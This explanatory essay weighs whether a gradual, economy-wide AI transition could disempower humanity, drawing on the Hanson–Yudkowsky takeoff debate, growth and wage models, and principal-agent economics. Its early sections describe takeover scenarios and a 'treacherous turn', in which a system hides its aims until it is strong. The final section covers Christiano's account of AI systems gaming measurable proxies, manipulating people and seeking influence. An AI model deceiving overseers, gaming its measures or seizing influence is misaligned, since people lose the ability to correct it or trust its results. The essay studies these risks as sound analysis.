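# Whether a distributed, economy-wide AI transition would still be catastrophic

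## The economists' case against sudden takeover, and the reply

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. For many years, the usual account of how this could happen began with a single project building an AI system that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and within days or months the system has outgrown the rest of the world combined. Writers call this "foom" or an intelligence explosion, but "local takeoff" is more exact because all the growth happens in one place. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this account in a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it famous.

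Some economists, especially Hanson, expect a distributed transition rather than a sudden takeover. AI progress and its gains would spread across many firms, sectors and countries, and nobody would get far ahead. Their critics reply that even if this forecast is right, people could lose control of the world through the ordinary workings of thousands of firms and governments, without any single AI causing it.

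### The argument from growth

Hanson argues against a sudden takeover in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Most past innovations were small and came from many industries and places. People also copied, traded and built on one another's inventions, so most of the world gained even from the largest. Hanson allows one exception, which is that humans displaced the species that came before them because those species could not share innovations well. Sharing has been the norm since then. To outpace everyone else, a single AI project would have to improve faster than the whole world economy, including rival AI projects, and do so before anyone could copy its methods.

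In this dispute, "lumpiness" means the degree to which progress arrives in a few big pieces instead of many small ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out the evidence. Hanson relies mainly on citations. If some fields advanced by rare leaps, a handful of papers in those fields should collect an unusual share of the citations. But the distribution looks much the same in every field, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small part of the total. The best locomotives since about 1800 show a similar pattern, with some jumps in the record but little of the total improvement coming from the biggest ones. Hanson concedes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he thinks it was no larger than other lumps in seventy years of computing.

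By 2023, Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent" in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a Quillette essay that Panickssery (2023) quotes at length in a post of the same name. Hanson argues that a local takeoff needs an advance that is very large, improves abilities across the board, and stays secret inside one project for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination rarer still. The system must also become an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and owners who test and monitor a very profitable product must fail to notice.

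*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) objects to this argument on the grounds that past growth trends cannot constrain a technology that works by a new mechanism, and that forecasters should reason from the mechanism instead. Even if Hanson is right about local takeoff, a different set of worries remains, and by 2019 many of the people most concerned about AI had shifted their focus to it.

### How the worry changed

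Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three steps in the older argument, from *Superintelligence*, that relied on the sudden jump. The first was that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. The second was that people could not solve the problem by trial and error. The third was that a system could take a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and stopping once it is strong. Without the jump, each step needs some other support.

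Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argued that misalignment could be dangerous without a sudden jump. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. In Christiano's version, many systems pursue easily measured targets, or come to seek influence, until people can no longer correct them. Other writers named dangers that do not depend on misalignment, such as deliberate misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski noted in 2019 that these newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, which was fair at the time.

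In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued against a view he kept hearing at the time, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, technology steadily leaking through trade and theft, and coalitions forming against any frontrunner. He later added a note saying that his original argument had made a big mistake. Hanson had heard many people say that they worried less about foom but had new fears just as serious, and he complained to AI Impacts that few of them explained why anyone should act early.

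*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Of those who answered, 69% had lowered their probability for single-system takeover since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may have come to think some other disaster would happen first, without finding fast takeoff any less plausible. Respondents also estimated how likely each of several scenarios was, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, including single-system takeover, and 20% for "other". Respondents' confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

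The worry about a sudden takeover has persisted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress so sharply that defences lag behind attacks and human oversight weakens. It also warns that people with privileged access to the best systems could use them to threaten existing institutions. But it grants that even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

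Researchers have also described slower paths to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are single abrupt events, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until they cross a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argued that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this literature makes the process look too smooth. He expects a series of turning points, some ending in backlash, new constraints or open conflict and some in disempowerment. If he is right, a distributed transition could be much more violent than the word "gradual" suggests.

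### Concentration, speed and control

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: how concentrated AI progress is, how fast it is, and whether humans keep control. Hanson's argument from growth is about concentration.

In December 2026 AI is spread across several companies and many businesses, but unevenly. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI,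 compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. According to Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. That comes close to the secrecy Hanson thought rare, but it doesn't look like a local takeoff, because two rivals have such models at once.

A distributed transition can still be fast, and Hanson expects this one to be. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a restatement of his position in which he expects the world economy, at some point in the next few centuries, to enter a transition of roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson still thinks people would do fine, even though this growth would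 be faster than any in history.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. A discontinuity favours the project that achieves it. If progress is fast but continuous, the leading projects may all advance together and leave everyone else very little time.

What AI can do also differs from what people have put it to work on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three stages that can run at different speeds. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are old by the standards of this field, but the 69-year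 gap between them may mean that researchers expect adoption to be very slow. Hanson told AI Impacts that a similar gap in earlier surveys looked to him like plain inconsistency, because if computers can do everything more cheaply, then they will.

A reader's summary beneath Adamczewski's essay points out that one AI system must be far ahead of the next-best system to seize the world, whereas humans could lose their influence if AI systems in general were far ahead of humans. A thousand evenly matched systems would meet that second condition as easily as one. The history of innovation is evidence about the gap between one project and its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about the gap between machines and people. A multipolar world, in which many actors are powerful and none can dictate to the others, could still have very few humans among the powerful.

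A distributed transition is not necessarily dangerous. The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that neither concentrated nor widely diffused AI is automatically safe. It also says that anyone who predicts catastrophe from a concentration of power has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail. Critics who predict disaster from a distributed transition need to explain the same things.

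### What losing control would mean

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper.

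Suppose that all income goes to humans today, and that human income then triples while the economy grows a hundredfold. The human share of income falls to 3%. This is relative disempowerment, though most people living through it might call it a boom. Now suppose that AI systems also bid for the land, energy and raw materials that people need, and the price of necessities rises tenfold. The tripled income now buys less than a third of the necessities it used to. The human share of income is still 3%, but the loss has become absolute for anyone who could barely afford necessities before. Kulveit and colleagues list this kind of competition for scarce resources as one way such a loss could happen.

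Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by any account if it were worldwide and permanent, because people who cannot feed or protect themselves may not survive. If it were local or temporary, it would be a more familiar kind of disaster. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, since humanity could no longer choose how to use the world's resources. If that loss is also irreversible, it meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe.

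Hanson disagrees. In the essay that Panickssery quotes, he describes AIs as humanity's descendants, its "mind children", and objects to the demand that people dominate them completely and forever. On that view, a shrinking human share of economic power is closer to an inheritance than to a defeat. The disagreement is about values, so no economic model will settle it. The human share still matters for a practical reason, because people who hold 3% of the world's economic power have little to defend themselves with if whoever holds the other 97% starts to bid for their land.

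### What the optimists claim

If local takeoff is unlikely, why expect a distributed transition to go well? Hanson's writings and interviews contain five separate answers.

1. Harms appear early and small. Hanson told AI Impacts that people will see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. He later added that a transition lasting a decade leaves ample time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to catch misbehaviour.

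2. Losses to unfaithful agents stay in proportion. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and the one paid to carry it out the agent. An agent whose principal cannot see all it knows and does can earn more than the market price of its service, and the extra is an agency rent. Hanson expects these rents, and the value that principals lose through poor service, to grow roughly in line with the activity itself. A world that gets twice as much done through agents loses about twice as much to them, and still comes out ahead.

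3. Rival AIs check one another. Advertisers already outmatch any single customer, Hanson argues in the essay that Panickssery quotes, and what protects customers is that they hear many competing persuaders and can take advice on whom to trust. The same would hold with AI. Now and then a venture would suffer something like a coup, but each would be only a small part of the world.

4. Owners of capital share the gains. AI workers are easy to copy, so competition should push their wages down to about what it costs to run them. Most of the value then lies in other assets, and people who own enough of those do well.

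5. Law and politics adapt. Large organisations are already far more capable than any individual, and people mostly keep them under control. Hanson expects the same of AI ventures, with better methods of control to come from experience of real systems.

The argument from growth supports only some of these answers. A world of many small ventures makes early failures more likely to stay small, and it supplies the rivals that are supposed to check one another. The claim about agents rests instead on the economics of delegation. The claim about capital depends on who owns what when the transition begins, and on whether property rights hold. Hanson concedes that AIs which must be paid might save, invest and eventually control most capital. He also divides the future into AIs, the people who own them and everyone else, and notes that almost everyone today is in the last group. He calls a fairly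 sudden shift to an AI-dominated economy likely enough to be worth considering.

Hanson's advice to put off work on AI's dangers has held up less well. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and compared early work on its dangers to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. He said effort would achieve more once there were concrete designs to study. Many such designs are now in daily use, so by his own reasoning the case for waiting is much weaker than it was.

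Economists also disagree about the politics. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to raise productivity but warns that it may concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. He proposes reinforcing the local foundations of those institutions, and he thinks the leading nations that adopt AI first will need the most caution.

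## What growth models say about speed, wages and the human share of income

Hanson's argument from growth treats AI as one more stream of small innovations. In the past few years, other economists have modelled AI directly to estimate how fast a distributed transition could go and what share of income people would still earn by working. Their results range from half a century of nearly unchanged growth to a collapse in wages within three years. Much of that spread comes from different assumptions about whether people keep any essential task that machines cannot do.

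### Weak links

The main argument for a slow transition comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. The paper models the economy as a fixed list of tasks. Either a person or a machine can do each task, firms choose whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from a person to a machine. Every task is essential, so a task that nobody has automated yet can hold down total output however productive the other tasks become. A task that does this is called a weak link.

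Jones gives the iPhone as an example in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) published. Apple has to design the phone, get the chips, and assemble, ship, sell and repair it. When the manufacturer Foxconn struggled to meet the required standard for one model, Apple had far fewer phones to sell, however good the design was.

How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If task i has weight aᵢ and output yᵢ, total output is

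Y = (Σ aᵢ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum and the result depends mostly on the scarce tasks. At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + …).

Suppose that all tasks have equal weight, each starts with an output of 1, and workers never switch tasks. Total output is then 1. If machines make half of the tasks infinitely productive, those tasks drop out of the sum and the other half contributes 0.5, so total output only doubles, to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If machines make 90% of tasks infinitely productive, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes as the last few tasks are automated.

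These results depend on workers not changing tasks. If everyone whose task was automated moved to one of the remaining tasks, output would rise fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The results depend even more on the value of σ, as this table of the same calculation shows.

| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
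| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so by this reasoning unlimited free software would add about 2% to GDP at σ = 0.5. Wages make up about two thirds of GDP. If machines did the work behind half of those wages infinitely well, GDP would rise by only 18% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

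They choose a low value of σ for two reasons. The first is that most published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1, and the average in one survey of the literature is 0.3. Those estimates also include the effect of automation, so σ should be no higher. The second reason is the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

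### What automation has done so far

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. When a firm first switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. In every sector they studied, machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

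They then asked what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it) would have disappeared. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the weak links soon limit growth, so growth depends on automating new tasks.

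The 87% estimate is shaky. No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people almost vanishes. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth drops to 57%. Balsinde's summary, in *Past Automation and Future*, of a talk the two gave in February 2026 put automation's share of past growth at around half. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

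### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research. The extra output funds more research. This feedback speeds up growth, though the weak links still slow it.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a steady growth rate. In the second, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so this result means that growth goes beyond what the model can describe.

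The long-run outcome depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, all national income goes to the owners of capital. If 3% of tasks stay with people for good, capital's share falls to zero because human work is the only scarce thing left. Growth then slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. If the human tasks dwindle but never quite run out, capital keeps roughly the share it has now. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years, so during that time people could not tell from growth statistics which case they were in.

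*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that little in the model is specific to AI. Firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, but in the model new ideas improve all tasks in the same way. The model also has no separate loop for AI systems that improve AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. These gaps are serious because AI could leave σ unchanged and still end the slow phase early, by taking over the remaining human tasks faster than any earlier machine did. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them.

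### A distributed transition can be fast

Even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is slow compared with Hanson's forecast of a decade-long transition to an economy that doubles every few months. In the restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he adds that growth might plausibly then jump to a still faster rate within a year or two. He gets these figures by extending the pattern of earlier changes in the growth rate.

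An economy that doubles every three months grows about 65,000-fold in four years. Voters who elected a government at the start of that period would next vote in an almost unrecognisable economy. Hanson forecasts that thousands of firms would share this growth, with none far ahead, but the institutions that oversee them would still have to work at roughly the firms' pace.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI's abilities are growing very fast but its effect on business is growing slowly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development,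 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet in McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%.

Weak links would explain this gap quite well, because a firm whose software costs almost nothing still has to win customers, satisfy regulators and move goods. But Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation starts with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which now looks much too low for work done on a computer. Physical work could keep the economy as a whole closer to that rate for longer.

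### Why the harms could come first

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits. Growth takes off only when machines have taken over almost every weak link, whereas an attacker only has to break one. In the formula above, with twenty equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, making one task infinitely productive raises total output by about 5%, while cutting one to a hundredth of its normal level lowers total output by 83%.

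Jones has in mind someone who uses a powerful AI system to attack the financial system, the electricity grid or a virology lab. He told the podcast that his simulations had at first reassured him, because they suggested people would have twenty or thirty years to prepare for dangerous AI as well as for changes in the job market. Then he realised that the delay applied only to AI's benefits. In June 2026 he said he was probably more worried than a year earlier, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model already seemed able to hack computers as well as the best humans.

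This is a problem for the view that sharing AI widely makes it safe. Jones argues that the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly because so few people can launch a weapon, and he asks what would happen if eight billion people could each launch one. The more widely AI spreads, the more people can do serious damage with it. The 83% figure overstates the case, because engineers can restore a power grid, banks keep backups, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. Still, Hanson expects early failures to be small because each venture is a small part of the world, and a small venture can do great damage if it breaks something everyone relies on.

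### Wages when machines can do everything

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether people will keep some essential task. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens if they don't. He assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. AGI makes it possible to automate every job, but some jobs may take so much compute that automating them isn't worth it.

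Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay the same size while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests that crafts, literature, hospitality, design and the work of judges may be supplementary.

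He then proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people did some bottleneck task, the rest of the economy would grow along with compute while the output of that task stayed fixed. The task would become more valuable until it was profitable to use compute for it. People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but their work is then worth only the compute it saves. If a system can do an accountant's job for $30,000 of compute a year, no firm will pay an accountant more than that.

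Wages for supplementary work also have a ceiling, because people keep that work only as long as they do it for less than the compute would cost. So although jobs in which customers prefer a human being may well survive, and people may enjoy them, they can't sustain the large human share of income that many people hope for unless the economy is unable to grow without them.

Because wages have a ceiling and output does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together about 10²¹, while the eventual physical limit for computing may be around 10⁵⁴. On the lowest figure for the brain, eight billion people still perform about 8,000 times as many operations a second as today's computers.

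That lead could disappear fairly soon. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate, computers would match all human brains in about ten years on the low figure and seventeen on the high one. In an economy that already had AGI, labour could then earn at most half of all income. Nobody knows how to compare the computing power of brains and chips accurately, so these timescales are only illustrations, but they are much shorter than the 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation.

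Wages can hold steady or rise even as the human share of income falls. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did before it. If they earned less, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, and the economy as a whole would gain. An efficient economy has no such gains left to make, so total wages can't have fallen. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If output then grows to 1,000 and total wages double to 120, the workers' share drops from 60% to 12%. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this would be relative but not absolute disempowerment.

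The gains would not reach everyone. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, wages adjust gradually as workers move to other tasks. If missing algorithms hold it back, each breakthrough can eliminate demand for a skill almost immediately, and people who lose the last task they were trained for take a sudden pay cut. Restrepo's title refers to a different kind of loss. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers could then no longer get their way by striking.

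### Can workers count on the gains?

Restrepo's chapter was published with a comment, *Discussion*, in which the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that the gains to workers are much less certain. They note that his proof compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already use many machines, so they could end up earning less than they do now, even if they never earned less than people could without machines. The economists also point out that materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth whatever AI can do.

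*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an earlier model that best illustrates the first objection. In it, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation leaves fewer tasks that need a person, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines produces more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. If automation gets too far ahead, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks until there are more people than those tasks need. Some workers then have to compete directly with machines, and wages drop to what a machine earns for the same work.

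Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year indefinitely.
- If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. The economy ends up growing by 18% a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

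With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their starting level, which is exactly what people in the model would earn if there were no machines. Restrepo's guarantee therefore strictly holds, but workers still lose nearly two thirds of their pay while the economy booms.

If some tasks always remain beyond machines, wages in this model keep rising unless firms automate more than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. That is about ten times the rate Jones and Tonetti measured for American business between 1950 and 2023, which was 1.7%. The fastest rate they found was 4.2%, in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. The gap between these rates and the 18% threshold is the best support in any of these models for the view that a distributed transition would be good for workers. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages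 collapse however much people save and invest.

Scarce resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, growth eventually stalls and wages keep falling as machines multiply, because people and machines draw on the same limited stock. This comes close to absolute disempowerment, and it could happen without hostile AI. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when resources are scarce, since people in the zone without AGI would compete with everyone else for land and energy. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

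Society could also reserve certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages considerably, but society would give up a growing fraction of output. Either policy would have to withstand constant pressure from firms and countries that would profit by violating it.

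*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, presents a milder picture. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, far beyond most economists' forecasts. Wages for cognitive work grow more slowly than they would without AI, and wages for other work grow faster. Fast growth alone evidently does not lower wages, at least while machines leave plenty for people to do.

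### Doubts about the compute

Restrepo's results also depend on compute growing without limit. In his model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if AI also does research. At today's rate of 2.5-fold a year, output would double about every nine months, which is close to what Hanson expects for quite different reasons. But compute can grow this fast today partly because it is a small part of the economy and investors keep moving money into it from other sectors. Once compute made up most of the economy, there would be little money in other sectors left to move.

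Thompson and colleagues have their own reasons for doubt. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018, and each further step in making chips smaller costs more. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that in many cases employing people would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling much faster than that, about 13-fold a year. That estimate leaves out the expense of fitting a system into a particular workplace, which may fall more slowly.

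### What the models leave out

Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household still collects the profits, so nobody in the model is left without income. In reality, most people live mainly on their wages, and what happens to them depends on how far income from capital can replace those wages. Jones told the podcast that dividing the gains was a hard problem in political economy and recommended asking a political scientist. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either would require a government that can tax the owners of nearly all the world's income, and Thompson and colleagues warn that those owners might hold overwhelming political power.

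The models also assume that property rights will be enforced. In Restrepo's model, wages have a minimum because people could always set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before. In practice, they would need land, energy and protection from richer neighbours who wanted both. He also argues that even if scarce resources pushed wages down, the combined income from labour, land and other resources would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. Landowners would benefit from this only as long as someone enforced their title.

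None of these models includes a misaligned AI either. They treat a machine as capital, like a lorry or a power station, which does the task its owner sets and earns the owner money. If machines earned 88% of all income, as in the example above, most of people's income would depend on those machines actually working for them.

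## Whether more capable agents serve people worse

Paul Christiano expects many AI systems to score well on whatever measure their owners use to check the work, without quite doing the tasks they were set. The owner of a very productive fleet of machines could then see excellent figures but get little of what those figures are supposed to measure. Hanson replies that economists know this problem well, and that it stays modest however clever the agents are.

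### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins by contrasting two tasks that sound alike: persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search it for whatever gets him to vote for her. These methods don't work for helping Bob decide, because no quick result shows whether an attempt succeeded. Helping him requires understanding what makes a decision good.

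Machine learning is large-scale trial and error, so it helps far more with the first task than with the second. Christiano also points out that it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than to increase their real control over resources. For now the two goals in each pair often go together, since one way to get fewer crime reports is to have fewer crimes. But a system that searches through many more strategies will also find more ways to improve the number without achieving the real goal. For example, a police force could suppress complaints, hide its own failures and give people a false sense of security.

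Christiano expects this to happen in many institutions at once. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating customers and capturing their regulators. Investors try to use the money from their shares in these companies to change the world, but their advisers have learned to persuade them that they are succeeding.

People would notice some of this and fix it with better measures and new rules, which Christiano thinks would work for a while. Eventually the whole arrangement would become too complicated for people to understand and repair themselves, so they would hand the repairs to AI systems that had also learned by trial and error to hit some measurable target. Human reasoning would then have less and less influence on where society goes, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. None of this requires a hostile AI, and Christiano discusses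 systems that seek influence for themselves only in the second half of the essay.

History gives some reason to doubt the story. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution societies have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has mostly got better. Schools teach to the test and managers manipulate quarterly profits, but neither has ruined a country. To explain why this time would be different, Christiano argues in the essay that people who understood the real goal have so far been able to keep up with those who gamed the measure, but will lose this ability once the gaming comes from systems that reason better than they do.

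### Hanson's reply

Hanson treats Christiano's story as a claim about agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he writes that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and that he knows of no support in this literature for an agency problem severe enough to ruin the principal.

In the principal-agent literature, delegation costs more when neither the principal nor rival agents can see what an agent knows and does, when results are a noisy measure of effort, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence is not one of these factors, and although economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, rents and losses in their models are still limited.

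In a textbook case, a worker can either work, at a personal cost of 10, or shirk. The project succeeds 80% of the time if the worker works and 40% of the time otherwise, and the employer sees only whether it succeeded. To get the worker to work, the employer has to offer a bonus of at least 25 for success, because working raises the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points and 40% of 25 is 10. The worker then collects 20 on average for effort that costs 10, and the difference of 10 is the agency rent. If success is worth 100, the employer keeps 60 on average, instead of the 70 that perfect supervision would leave. Doubling both the value of success and the cost of effort doubles the rent to 20 and the employer's share to 120, so the two grow in proportion, as Hanson expects. A cleverer worker could not extract more, because the only hidden choice is whether to work.

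Hanson also asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs ministers to manage a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ministers, or worst with the most capable ones, and he suspects the opposite. He allows that delegating to AI may be special, but he puts the burden of argument on those who think it differs radically from the cases economists have studied.

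### Deposed kings and missing models

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looked at real cases of the child monarch. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Advisers have deposed adult rulers too. Armstrong thinks these cases differ from Hanson's because economists mostly study agents inside strong institutions, where a court or a rival punishes anyone who goes too far. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will be able to restrain powerful AI systems, which is a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

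The examples are weaker evidence about ability than they seem. A list of deposed kings leaves out the kings whose ministers served them well. One of Armstrong's readers objected that the useful comparison is whether child rulers lost power more often than adults did, but nobody in the exchange counted the cases. The examples do show that an agent's gain isn't limited to the value of the job, since a minister can take the kingdom.

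Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature with this dispute in mind and consulted several economists. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, as Hanson says, but this is weak evidence because they have hardly ever modelled an agent smarter than its employer. Carlier and Davidson add that results in this field are brittle, because a small change in the assumptions can completely change the best contract.

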